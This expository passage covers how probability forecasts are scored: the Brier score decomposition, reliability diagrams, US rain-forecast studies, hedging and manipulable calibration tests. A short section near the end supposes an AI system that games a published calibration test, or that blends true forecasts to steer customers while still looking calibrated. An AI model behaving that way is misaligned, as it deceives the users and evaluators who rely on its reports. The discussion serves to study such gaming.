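The next step is to average over the groups, giving each a weight equal to its share of the forecasts. The first part becomes the calibration term. For the second part, write b for the base rate, the overall share of wet days. The weighted average of o is b. The weighted average of o² is b² plus the weighted average of (o − b)², by the usual rule that a mean square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Subtracting one from the other, the second part comes to

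b(1 − b) − average of (o − b)²

and the whole score is

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration is the average of (f − o)², resolution is the average of (o − b)², and uncertainty is b(1 − b). Meteorologists usually call the first term "reliability", which is confusing because a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates occasions when rain is likely from those when it is not, so a larger value is better.

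Suppose that a forecaster issues 100 forecasts using only three probabilities:

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Wet days | Observed frequency | Calibration: number × (f − o)² | Resolution: number × (o − 0.36)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0 | 3.38 |
| 40% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.588 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 0 | 3.872 |
| All | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.30 | 7.84 |

Dividing the totals by 100 gives a calibration term of 0.003 and a resolution of 0.0784. Uncertainty is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.2304. The Brier score is 0.003 − 0.0784 + 0.2304 = 0.155, and averaging the 100 squared errors directly gives the same answer. Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.2304, so the skill is 1 − 0.155/0.2304, or about 0.33.

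Murphy's original derivation was long. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms more simply by comparing three Brier scores. The forecasts as issued score 0.155. Changing every 40% to the 50% that the record supports lowers the score to 0.152. Forecasting 36% every day would have scored 0.2304. The calibration term is the difference between the first two scores, which the forecaster lost by stating the wrong numbers. Resolution is the difference between the last two, which the forecaster gained by sorting the days into groups. Here resolution is about 26 times as large as the calibration term.

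The uncertainty term depends on the weather, not the forecaster. It is largest, at 0.25, when rain falls on half of all days. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, someone who always says 1% will score 0.0099, which looks far better than 0.155 but takes no skill. The difference in raw Brier scores between a wet place and a dry one therefore mostly reflects their climates.

### Calibrated and useless

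The forecaster who says 36% every day is perfectly calibrated, since rain follows 36% of the forecasts. The calibration term is zero, but so are the resolution and the skill, because the forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. A forecasting service could therefore truthfully advertise perfect calibration while giving its customers no more information than an almanac.

The opposite failure is a forecaster who says 0% before every wet day and 100% before every dry one. These forecasts get the worst possible Brier score, 1, but have perfect resolution, so anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the numbers and have perfect forecasts. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) describes calibration as an absence of systematic mistakes and resolution as high information content. With a long enough record, users can correct systematic mistakes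 that persist, even if they understand nothing about how the forecasts were made, but they cannot use the record to add information that the forecasts never contained.

Sharpness, which means often using probabilities close to 0% or 100%, is easy to confuse with resolution. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured before the weather happens. Someone who tosses a coin each morning and announces either 0% or 100% is as sharp as possible. Sharpness is useful only if the forecasts are also calibrated. In that case, sharpness and resolution are equal, because the observed frequencies spread out exactly as far as the forecasts do.

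### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and how often the event then happened on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

The 100 forecasts produce three points. The first, at 10% across and 10% up, lies on the diagonal. The second, at 40% across and 50% up, is ten percentage points above the diagonal, which means it rained more often than the forecasts implied. The third, at 80% across and 80% up, is also on the diagonal. A small bar chart in the corner usually shows how many forecasts each point represents, here 50, 30 and 20.

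A horizontal line marks the base rate, 36%. If all the points lay on it, rain would be equally likely whatever the forecaster said. The calibration term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the numbers in the bar chart, and the resolution is the same average for distances to the horizontal line. Many diagrams add a third line halfway between the other two. A point improves the skill score if it is closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line. At a forecast of 40%, the halfway line is at 38%, so the middle point, at 50%, improves the score even though it is miscalibrated.

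Different faults leave different patterns:

- If the points all lie above the diagonal, the forecasts are biased low, and if they all lie below it, they are biased high.
- If the points rise less steeply than the diagonal, the forecaster is overconfident. Rain might follow 25% of the 10% forecasts and only 70% of the 90% forecasts, in which case less extreme probabilities would have done better.
- If the points rise more steeply than the diagonal, the forecaster is underconfident and could have used more extreme probabilities.
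- If the points run level, the forecasts have no resolution.

Brier printed an early record that has two of these faults at once. He grouped 85 forecasts of rain into five classes:

| Forecast probability | Observed frequency of rain |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

When each class is plotted at its midpoint, every point falls below the diagonal, so the forecaster's probabilities of rain were too high. The points also rise only about half as steeply as the diagonal. Still, rain was generally more frequent when he gave it a higher probability, and a user who had seen the table could have made use of the forecasts by treating "90%" as an even chance. Brier commented that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

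With only 85 forecasts in five classes, some of those frequencies could easily be several percentage points out. The same is true of the 40% forecasts in the worked example. If 40% was the right probability for all 30 days, there would still be 15 or more wet days about 18% of the time, and the 99% range for the observed frequency runs from 17% to 63%. The point at 50% is therefore weak evidence of a fault. With 3,000 such forecasts and 1,500 wet days, the point would be in the same place, but the range would be only 38% to 42%, so the point would be strong evidence of a fault. Readers need the bar chart of forecast counts to tell these cases apart.

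Many systems issue probabilities such as 37.2%, which may never occur twice, so verifiers have to group neighbouring values into bins. The width of the bins affects the result. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0% chance of rain on half the days and a 20% chance on the other half, and it rains on 10% of the days in each half. Separate bins for the two forecasts show that they are miscalibrated, but a single bin from 0% to 20% hides this because the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 10%. If every forecast has its own bin, each observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, and every forecaster gets a perfect score for resolution.

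Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, measured the effect of binning using 4,928 forecasts of whether parts of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. The true Brier score was 0.19, but with very few bins the sum of Murphy's three terms was up to 25% higher. They showed that two further terms, for the variation inside the bins, account for the difference. Rounding the forecasts seems to do less harm. When Sangster and Manker cut the number of permitted rain probabilities from twelve to six, the Brier score got worse by 0.4% to 1.6%.

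### The American rain forecasts

The United States has the best-known long record of probability forecasts by human forecasters. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) traces it to the Travelers Weather Service in Hartford, Connecticut, which began issuing rain probabilities in 1955. Government forecasters followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957, and the National Weather Service extended the practice nationwide in 1965. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports that both forecasters and the public resisted at first. By the 1980s, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, meteorology was the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail.

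In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed operational and experimental programmes and concluded that weather forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1981 review for the US Office of Naval Research, also described the forecasters as "quite well calibrated" and noted that they typically had several years' experience of assessing probabilities.

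That skill did not carry over to a closely related question. Between November 1972 and March 1973, Winkler and Murphy had 14 forecasters in St. Louis give several probabilities each time they were on duty, and checked them against a network of 20 rain gauges. The forecasters' probabilities of rain at a given point, which they estimated every day at work, were "quite reliable". Their probabilities of rain somewhere in the area, meaning at one or more of the gauges, were on average considerably lower than the observed frequency. Murphy and Winkler reported that on 59 occasions, nearly 8% of the total, the forecasters gave the whole area a lower chance of rain than one of the points inside it, which is impossible because rain at any of those points counts as rain in the area.

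Confusion about the definitions may have contributed to the problem. In a survey of almost 700 National Weather Service forecasters, only 40% preferred the official meaning of a rain probability, the average chance at a point, while 36% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area. However, the St. Louis forecasters had the definitions printed on their response sheets. Their daily forecasts were good evidence of calibration, but it would have been wrong to assume that this calibration extended to the second question.

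### Thirteen million forecasts

Bickel, Floehr and Kim reported a much larger test in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011). Every day from November 2008 to October 2010, at 6 p.m. Eastern time, they collected probability of precipitation (PoP) forecasts for 734 weather stations across the contiguous United States from three providers' public websites. The National Weather Service (NWS) supplied forecasts for one to three days ahead, The Weather Channel for one to nine days, and the company CustomWeather for one to fourteen. After discarding invalid forecasts and doubtful observations, they had 12,805,373 forecasts with matching outcomes.

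Even at this scale, the comparison required judgement. The first two providers forecast rain for a 12-hour period, and it rained in 22% of those periods. CustomWeather forecast rain for the full 24 hours, and it rained in 31% of those. CustomWeather's task therefore had more uncertainty, and its raw Brier scores would look worse even if it were equally skilful. The researchers compared skill scores instead, though they cautioned that a skilful 24-hour forecast does not guarantee a skilful 12-hour one. The National Weather Service did not display a probability of 0% and seldom displayed 10%, so the researchers counted a blank as 0%, as most users presumably would.

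These are the skill scores against the observed frequency of rain, with the cool season (October to March) first and the warm season second:

| Days ahead | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 / 0.358 | 0.420 / 0.330 | 0.438 / 0.312 |
| 2 | 0.409 / 0.295 | 0.369 / 0.278 | 0.405 / 0.295 |
| 3 | 0.329 / 0.223 | 0.269 / 0.199 | 0.345 / 0.255 |
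| 6 | none issued | 0.117 / 0.102 | 0.154 / 0.128 |
| 7 | none issued | 0.056 / 0.038 | −0.099 / −0.086 |
| 9 | none issued | −0.080 / −0.147 | −0.171 / −0.132 |
| 14 | none issued | none issued | −0.269 / −0.197 |

The forecaster in the worked example, with a skill of 0.33, would have been about as good as the National Weather Service three days ahead in winter. The Weather Channel did slightly worse than the National Weather Service, whose forecasts were free. Time zones could explain part of the gap, because the Weather Channel's lead times were up to three hours longer in the West. But in the Northeast, where the lead times matched, the National Weather Service still did better in both seasons.

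Much of the calibration was poor by a strict standard. Bickel and colleagues drew a 99% range around the diagonal, and most of the National Weather Service's points fell outside it. Of its one-day forecasts for the warm season, only those of 10% and 90% fell inside, though those of 20% and 30% came close. The Service's probabilities were also too low on average. Its three-day forecasts for the warm season averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. CustomWeather's one-day forecasts in that season were the most biased, averaging 26% against an observed 32.4%. When The Weather Channel forecast a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, more often than when it forecast 80%.

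The test is very demanding, though. For 20,000 forecasts of 40%, the permitted range is less than one percentage point either side, so a harmless error will fail the test. The range also assumes that the forecasts are independent, but one storm can wet dozens of stations on the same afternoon, and the researchers acknowledge that allowing for this would widen it. The size of the terms is a better guide to what matters. For the National Weather Service, resolution was about ten times as large as the penalty for miscalibration. Over the lead times at which the forecasts were any good, resolution fell steadily as lead time increased but calibration hardly changed, so a three-day forecast can be as well calibrated as a one-day forecast while containing less information.

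CustomWeather stated its probabilities to the nearest 1%, and in most cases rain was slightly more likely when the stated probability was one percentage point higher. The company's forecasters, or their software, could therefore make finer distinctions than most people would have guessed, which could only be detected with a record of this size.

Beyond six or seven days the skill scores were negative, so users would have done better to rely on the long-run frequency of rain. As the forecaster runs out of information, forecasts should drift towards that frequency, and their skill should fall to zero and stay there. The Weather Channel's forecasts instead became sharper. In the warm season their variance fell from 0.045 at one day ahead to 0.021 at six, then rose to 0.057 at nine, so they were sharpest when the forecaster had the least information. CustomWeather's chief executive told the researchers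 that its data beyond that distance contained no proper rain probabilities, so the company had been deriving them from forecast rainfall totals, by a method that needed improvement. The Weather Channel also avoided saying 50% because it believed that users would take it for ignorance, although 50% is more than twice the usual chance of rain.

At The Weather Channel, human forecasters adjusted the probabilities for the first six days and rarely touched the later ones, which came almost directly from computer systems. Bickel and colleagues conclude that the humans seemed to add considerable skill. They may be right, but the later days are also harder to forecast, and the study has no machine forecasts for the early days to compare. They also note that recalibrating the forecasts from their own record would have given positive skill at every lead time, though it would have made the long-range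 forecasts less sharp. So somebody needed to check the computer's probabilities against what had happened, but a simple statistical correction might have been enough.

### When the climate moved

Using a forecaster's past errors to correct new forecasts works only while the errors stay the same. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, examined a case in which the weather had shifted. The Climate Prediction Center, part of the National Weather Service, issues outlooks for the coming month and for three-month seasons up to about a year ahead. For each of 102 areas of the country, forecasters gave the probability that the temperature would fall in the coolest, middle or warmest third of the area's temperatures from 1961 to 1990, and did the same for rain and snow. If they had no basis for favoring any third, they gave each a probability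 of one in three.

By the late 1990s the thirds were no longer equal. For seasons starting two weeks after the forecast, the average forecast probability of a warm season was 35%, but about 49% of seasons were warm. The average forecast probability of a cool season was 32%, but about 25% were cool. On a reliability diagram, the points for warm seasons lie mostly above the diagonal and the points for cool seasons mostly below it. The forecasts had a similar bias towards dry weather. Wilks compares the user to a gambler who calculates the odds for two fair dice when one of them has two sixes and no three.

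The diagrams show that the temperature outlooks were worth keeping, although someone who saw only their very low overall skill scores would probably have discarded them. Warm seasons were clearly more common when the forecasters gave them a higher probability, and the points rose more steeply than the diagonal, so the forecasters could have been bolder. Bias kept the skill scores low despite this success. For those same seasons, an average miss of 14 percentage points adds at least 0.138², or 0.019, to the Brier score, while resolution subtracts only 0.012. The rain and snow outlooks were less successful, and overall were useful only up to about two and a half months ahead. In the north-central and north-eastern states they were probably not useful at all.

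The record also contains fewer independent outcomes than the number of probabilities suggests. Each month's maps contained 2,856 probabilities for cool or dry outcomes alone, but neighbouring areas tend to have the same weather, the three-month seasons overlap, and a national map seldom had more than three main features. All the outcomes came from four years of weather. Those years may have been unusually warm partly by chance, but the forecasts were still too cool for them.

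An earlier series of these outlooks, which the centre replaced at the end of 1994, had been well calibrated, though much more cautious. Its good record did not protect users from the bias in the outlooks that replaced it. Wilks derived a correction that would have removed the bias from the 1995–98 outlooks, but cautioned against expecting it to work for later ones, because the forecasters had by then noticed the problem and begun to allow for the changing climate themselves.

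## How a forecaster can earn a good score without deserving it

The forecasters Wilks studied were trying to predict the season, but a forecaster can instead choose forecasts to improve their score. Brier worried about this in the paper that introduced the Brier score. He wrote that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect one's score than to work out the weather, so a forecaster may end up "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to do so.

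### Why squared errors reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and that her employer scores her by absolute error, the plain gap between forecast and outcome. If she announces a probability f, she loses 1 − f if it rains and f if it does not. On average she expects to lose

0.7(1 − f) + 0.3f = 0.7 − 0.4f

which keeps falling as f rises, so she does best to announce 100%. She should do the same if she believes 51%, and at 49% she should announce 0%. If the employer squares the errors, she expects to lose

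0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f² = 0.21 + (f − 0.7)²

which is smallest when f is 70%.

| She announces | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, define hedging as announcing a probability other than the one you believe. A score is proper if hedging cannot improve its expected value, and strictly proper if hedging always makes that value worse. Infinitely many scores are strictly proper, including the Brier score and the logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

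A proper score can easily stop being proper when it is turned into a skill score, which compares it with the score of a reference forecast by division. The Brier score survives this if the reference is a base rate from earlier years. If the reference is the frequency of rain in the same period as the forecasts, Jolliffe and Stephenson point out, the skill score is proper only in the limit of a very long record, because the divisor then depends on the weather in that period. The divisor is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for ten days with one wet day and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for ten days with five, so the same error counts almost three times as much in the drier spell. A forecaster in a dry place could therefore gain slightly by giving lower probabilities than she believes. The effect would be negligible over the 12.8 million American forecasts, but it might not be over a single month.

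A proper score also cannot treat all unskilled forecasters alike. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every day knows no more about tomorrow than someone who says 60% every day, but if it rains on 30% of days, the first will get a better Brier score. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over separate forecasts can avoid this. They prefer to keep the score proper, and suggest giving forecasters credit for skill only if they beat the best score an unskilled forecast could have earned.

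### Consistency, quality and value

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is agreement between the forecasts and the weather that followed. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecasts to make decisions.

A forecast can have one of consistency, quality and value without having the others. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather and honestly gives the base rate is consistent, but her forecasts have little quality. An excellent forecast has no value to someone who carries an umbrella every day. Saying "rain tomorrow" when you are only 70% sure is inconsistent even if it rains. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes Murphy as calling the widespread practice of ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency".

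Verifiers can measure the quality of forecasts but cannot see what a forecaster believes. Under a proper score, she has to state what she believes to get the best expected score. That incentive fails if she cares more about something else, such as keeping her audience happy.

### The Weather Channel's extra rain

Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected about 169,000 of the company's online forecasts for 42 American cities from November 2004 to January 2006. The same-day forecasts gave an average 23% chance of rain, but it rained only 18% of the time. From April to September the average forecast was 26%, and it again rained 18% of the time. The error was mainly in the low forecasts. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, but rain followed only 5.5% of the nearly 5,000 forecasts of 20%.

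Eight and nine days ahead, the company avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. It forecast 60% on 6,388 occasions and 50% on only 200. Neither forecast made much sense that far ahead, because nine days out it rained between 12% and 32% of the time, whatever probability the company gave.

A common explanation for the extra rain is commercial. People complain when they get soaked after a dry forecast, but mostly forget about carrying an umbrella in sunshine. A company that weighted squared errors on wet days a little over four times as heavily as those on dry days would do best to announce a 20% chance of rain when it believed the chance was 5.5%.

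Bickel and Kim do not mention this motive. They worked out a more mundane explanation with help from a meteorologist at the company. Its forecasters set the probabilities indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then made the smallest change to the probabilities that would fit the new description. The cut-off for a dry forecast was 29%, so the software seems to have treated all the probabilities below it as much the same.

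The software explains the calibration figures better than a preference for overstating the chance of rain does. A preference that turns 5.5% into 20% would also turn 40% into 74%, and the middling forecasts were not inflated anything like that much. In the later comparison with the National Weather Service, it rained after 84% of the company's next-day forecasts of 70%, more often than one would expect if the company habitually exaggerated. The company may still have worried about surprise rain on days it had called dry, and it deliberately avoided forecasting 50%.

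Most users probably lost little. On average, people in the umbrella survey wanted a chance of rain above 50% before taking an umbrella, so hearing 20% instead of 5.5% would not have changed what they did. But a builder who won't pour concrete when the chance of rain is 15% or higher would have lost 100 working days to avoid five or six wet ones. The error in the 20% forecasts added about 0.006 to a same-day Brier score of 0.095, and the same-day forecasts still had a skill of 36% against climatology. The eight-day forecasts were more harmful, with a skill of −12%.

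### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

Journalists and courts also judge forecasters, usually after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2007–08 financial crisis, which made the reputations of the economists who had predicted it. Another is the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. Prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial over the lack of a warning, and in 2012 a court sentenced each to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which had been reduced to two years.

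If people check forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster can get the best score by always predicting disaster. Finley correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornado occasions in his record. Someone who had forecast a tornado on all 2,803 occasions would have been right about all 51, and nobody would have counted the 2,752 false alarms because nobody would have checked the forecasts on days without a tornado.

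Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and show that it also affects forecasts of amounts. They simulated 10,000 outcomes in which a third of the variance was predictable. One forecaster knew the predictable part and another always gave the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but always added two and a half standard deviations. These were their mean squared errors:

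| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Overall, the extremist's errors are ten times as large as the best forecaster's, but the extremist scores better on the cases that make the news. This reversal disappears when most of the variance is predictable, because an honest expert can then forecast the extremes too. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that nobody can forecast well.

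Grouping forecasts by outcome before judging them is unfair even if nobody exaggerates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes an imaginary shop that has sold out of strawberries by midday, whose managers ask whether the forecast was high enough. That forecast will tend to look too low even if the shop's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because the managers picked that day for its unusually high demand.

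Sorting forecasts by their stated probability, as a reliability diagram does, doesn't cause this problem. But Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the score improper. A forecaster then does best by scaling the probability of each outcome in proportion to its weight, as the imaginary company that feared wet days did.

A verifier who cares most about extremes can choose high thresholds in advance and score each forecaster's probability of exceeding them on every occasion, including calm ones. On a score of this kind, where lower is better, the extremist got 0.575 and the best forecaster 0.018. The forecaster who always gave the long-run average got 0.019, so the score heavily penalized exaggeration but gave the best forecaster very little credit for knowing more.

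### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows that it rains on 36% of days can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 36% chance of rain every day. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can become calibrated without even knowing how often it rains.

Forecasting can be treated as a game against an opponent called Nature. Each day the forecaster announces a probability of rain, knowing only the past, and Nature decides whether it rains. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make it rain whenever the rule gives less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. The forecaster can counter this by choosing the probability partly at random. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) state the usual assumption in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, which is that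 Nature may see everything the forecaster does except the random draw.

To see why randomness helps, suppose that it has rained a little too often after the forecaster's 40% forecasts and a little too seldom after her 50% forecasts. Rain would make the 40% record worse but the 50% record better, and a dry day would do the opposite. If she picks between the two numbers at random with the right odds, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whether or not it rains. The accumulated gaps between her forecasts and the outcomes therefore stay small relative to the number of forecasts. She calculates her probabilities entirely from her past forecasts and their outcomes, without examining current weather conditions.

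In a later survey, *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) give a short proof of a slightly weaker version of the result. If Nature had to reveal its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could calculate each day's chance of rain, round it slightly and be well calibrated. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that she has a random strategy that does as well without seeing Nature's strategy.

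The guarantee takes time to work. Gupta and Ramdas prove that, in general, the calibration error of such methods cannot shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes at least four times as many forecasts.

A suspicious tester might check the forecasts separately for Sundays, or for days after rain. According to the 2011 survey, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that a forecaster with no knowledge can still pass such checks. The forecaster can eventually be calibrated at the same time on every subset of days that a computer program could select using past data.

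### The wider theorems and their assumptions

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result far beyond calibration. His theorem assumes that:

- the test uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, and gives a verdict of pass or fail after a finite number of periods;
- whatever process produces the outcomes, a forecaster who announces its true probabilities will pass with high probability, say 95%;
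- the forecaster knows the test, can randomize without Nature seeing the draw, and has unlimited computing power.

Under these conditions, some forecasting method that requires no knowledge of the process passes the test with at least the same 95% probability on every possible sequence of outcomes.

The result depends largely on the second assumption, because a test that has to pass an honest expert in any conceivable world must be lenient. After a single day, for example, it could hardly fail someone who said 50%. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because a random choice among tests of this kind is itself a test of this kind, and the forecaster can prepare for it.

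A tester could also drop the deadline and keep watching until something looks wrong. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass these tests too, if the tests use only the next-period forecasts made as the data came in. Shmaya (2008) extended this result to tests that need not reach a failing verdict in finite time.

Some tests do resist manipulation, but they need predictions about situations that have not arisen. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed one in which the expert must start by giving a complete theory, which states the probability of the next outcome after every possible history. Whatever random method an ignorant expert uses to choose a theory, there are sequences of outcomes on which the theory is certain to fail. This guarantee is modest, because Olszewski and Sandroni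 do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to meet one of those sequences, and they do not confidently recommend the test. A weather model comes fairly close to a complete theory, because anyone with the program can run it from a starting state that never occurred, but a company that publishes only tomorrow's chance of rain gives no predictions for such states.

### How to catch an ignorant forecaster

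Weather services seldom judge a forecaster in isolation, and comparing forecasters changes the result. Al-Najjar and Weinstein studied a test that compares two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), they found that either the test identifies the informed forecaster or the other's forecasts are close to hers.

Feinberg and Stewart proposed a related test, cross-calibration, which *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes. The test checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose forecaster A says 50% every day, and it rains on half of all days. A passes an ordinary calibration test. But if it rains on 90% of the days when forecaster B says 90%, A fails the cross-calibration test. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass whatever the others do, while an ignorant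 one has a chance of passing only for a set of processes that is small in a topological sense.

Both results require at least one forecaster to know the truth. Foster and Vohra report in their survey a theorem by Olszewski and Sandroni that if none of the forecasters knows it, they can each produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test. Both results also require that the ignorant forecaster not know the rival's method, since a forecaster who knows both that method and the rule for comparing forecasts knows the whole test.

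Another reply is to score resolution as well as calibration, as the Brier score does. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), where wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% is as well calibrated as one who gets every day right, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a score of 0. But a proper score can't serve as a pass-or-fail test on its own. Foster and Vohra point out in their survey that the tester would have to know the best attainable score, which depends on how predictable the weather is.

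Limits on computing power also help the tester. Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test in which the data can encode a large number followed by its factors. When a correct list of factors appears, the test fails any forecaster who gave it a low probability. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster would need to factor large numbers efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt ordinary computers can do. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be suspicious when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

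Testers can also rule out some theories in advance, but they then risk failing an honest expert whose true theory is among those excluded. Or they can replace the test with a contract. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) found that contracts based on verifying a theory cannot separate informed experts from uninformed ones, but that some contracts based on refuting it can. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) shows that it is easier to write a contract that experts accept and charlatans refuse when experts can gather more information. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* questions the purpose of testing, since the literature seldom specifies how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is informed. A farmer deciding whether to bring in the harvest mainly needs forecasts that lead to better decisions.

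### A capable system that wants to pass

Suppose an AI system aims to pass a published calibration test. The theorems imply that a pass would be almost no evidence of knowledge. The system would not have to be very capable, because the bookkeeping method is simple. Passing every test covered by Sandroni's theorem is harder, and Foster and Vohra suggest that the computation needed may grow exponentially with the length of the record. A more capable system could pass more of these tests, but perhaps not all of them.

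The theorems do not imply that such a system could fake skill. If the weather were a series of fair coin tosses, nobody could expect to beat a constant forecast of 50%, so no method can guarantee positive skill on every sequence. The National Weather Service's one-day forecasts had a skill of 0.36 to 0.47 over two years and hundreds of stations, and a system like that could not plausibly have produced this result. A long record of skill against a demanding reference forecast is therefore good evidence that a forecaster has real information, even if nobody can follow how the forecaster used it.

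A very capable system is more likely to know too much than too little. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who knows the true probabilities, has her own aims and must pass a calibration test. Its main result is that she can blend her truthful forecasts into averages, which makes them less informative, but cannot make them more extreme than the truth.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0% on a third of days, 30% on another third and 70% on the rest. Customers planning a party will hire a hall if the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more, and the forecaster wants to fill the hall. She forecasts 0% on the first group of days and 50% on all the others. It rains after half of her 50% forecasts, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her customers hire the hall on twice as many days as they would if she told the truth. Her Brier score is 0.167, compared with 0.140 for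 honest forecasts and 0.222 for always forecasting the base rate. Her skill score is therefore 0.25, compared with 0.37 for honest forecasts.

A proper score penalizes her, but she needs only a respectable score. Customers who don't know that 0.37 was possible will see a calibrated forecaster with a fair amount of skill. A rival who could tell the 30% days from the 70% days would quickly expose her, and in meteorology several services forecast the same rain. If one system were far ahead of the others, perhaps no rival would know enough to notice what it left out.

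## How weather services publish and compare their records

A rival can expose a weak forecaster only if their records can be compared. Weather services make this possible by sharing their observations, agreeing on scores, and exchanging and publishing the results. The scores then influence which models the services run and how much they leave to human forecasters.

Weather services began by sharing observations, because the weather that reaches one country next week is over another country today. Shuman (1977), in *Numerical Weather Prediction*, describes a telecommunications circuit that circled the world through Washington, Tokyo, Melbourne, New Delhi, Cairo, Moscow, Prague, Offenbach, Paris and Bracknell, with feeder lines from each. American and Soviet meteorologists could therefore make and check their forecasts using many of the same readings, even during the Cold War. Snell (2026)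 reports in *Behind every forecast* that ECMWF now works with international partners to find anomalies in the incoming data. This protects the scores as well as the forecasts, since a faulty thermometer can make a good forecast look wrong.

### When computers drew level with people

American meteorologists have a score record that goes back to 1947, so when computers arrived there was a human record to compare them with. Hirano, in *The Limited-Area Fine-Mesh Model 36-Hour S1 Score Record*, explains that the S1 score began as a way of grading the government's own forecasters. It measures how well they predicted pressure gradients, the differences in pressure between neighbouring points, which drive the wind:

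S1 = 100 × (sum of the errors in the gradients) / (sum of the gradients, using the forecast or the observed one, whichever is larger)

A perfect forecast scores 0. Suppose the pressure differs by 8 hectopascals (hPa) between two points and the forecaster predicted a difference of 5. The score for that pair is 100 × 3/8, or 37.5. A prediction of 11 is also wrong by 3 but scores 100 × 3/11, or about 27, so a forecaster in doubt could score slightly better by exaggerating the difference.

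Computer forecasts went into daily use in 1955 but were poor at first. Brennek (2026), in *The decade the forecast got good*, quotes Shuman's later verdict that the early models had "very serious defects" and that the first effective one came in 1958. That model treated the whole depth of the atmosphere as a single layer and calculated only how the winds carried the air's spin from place to place. It worked best about 5.5 km up, where the pressure is 500 hPa and half the atmosphere's mass lies below. Computer forecasts were starting to beat manual ones at that level by 1960, according to Brennek's *The IBM 7090 Era in Numerical Weather Prediction (1959–1969)*.

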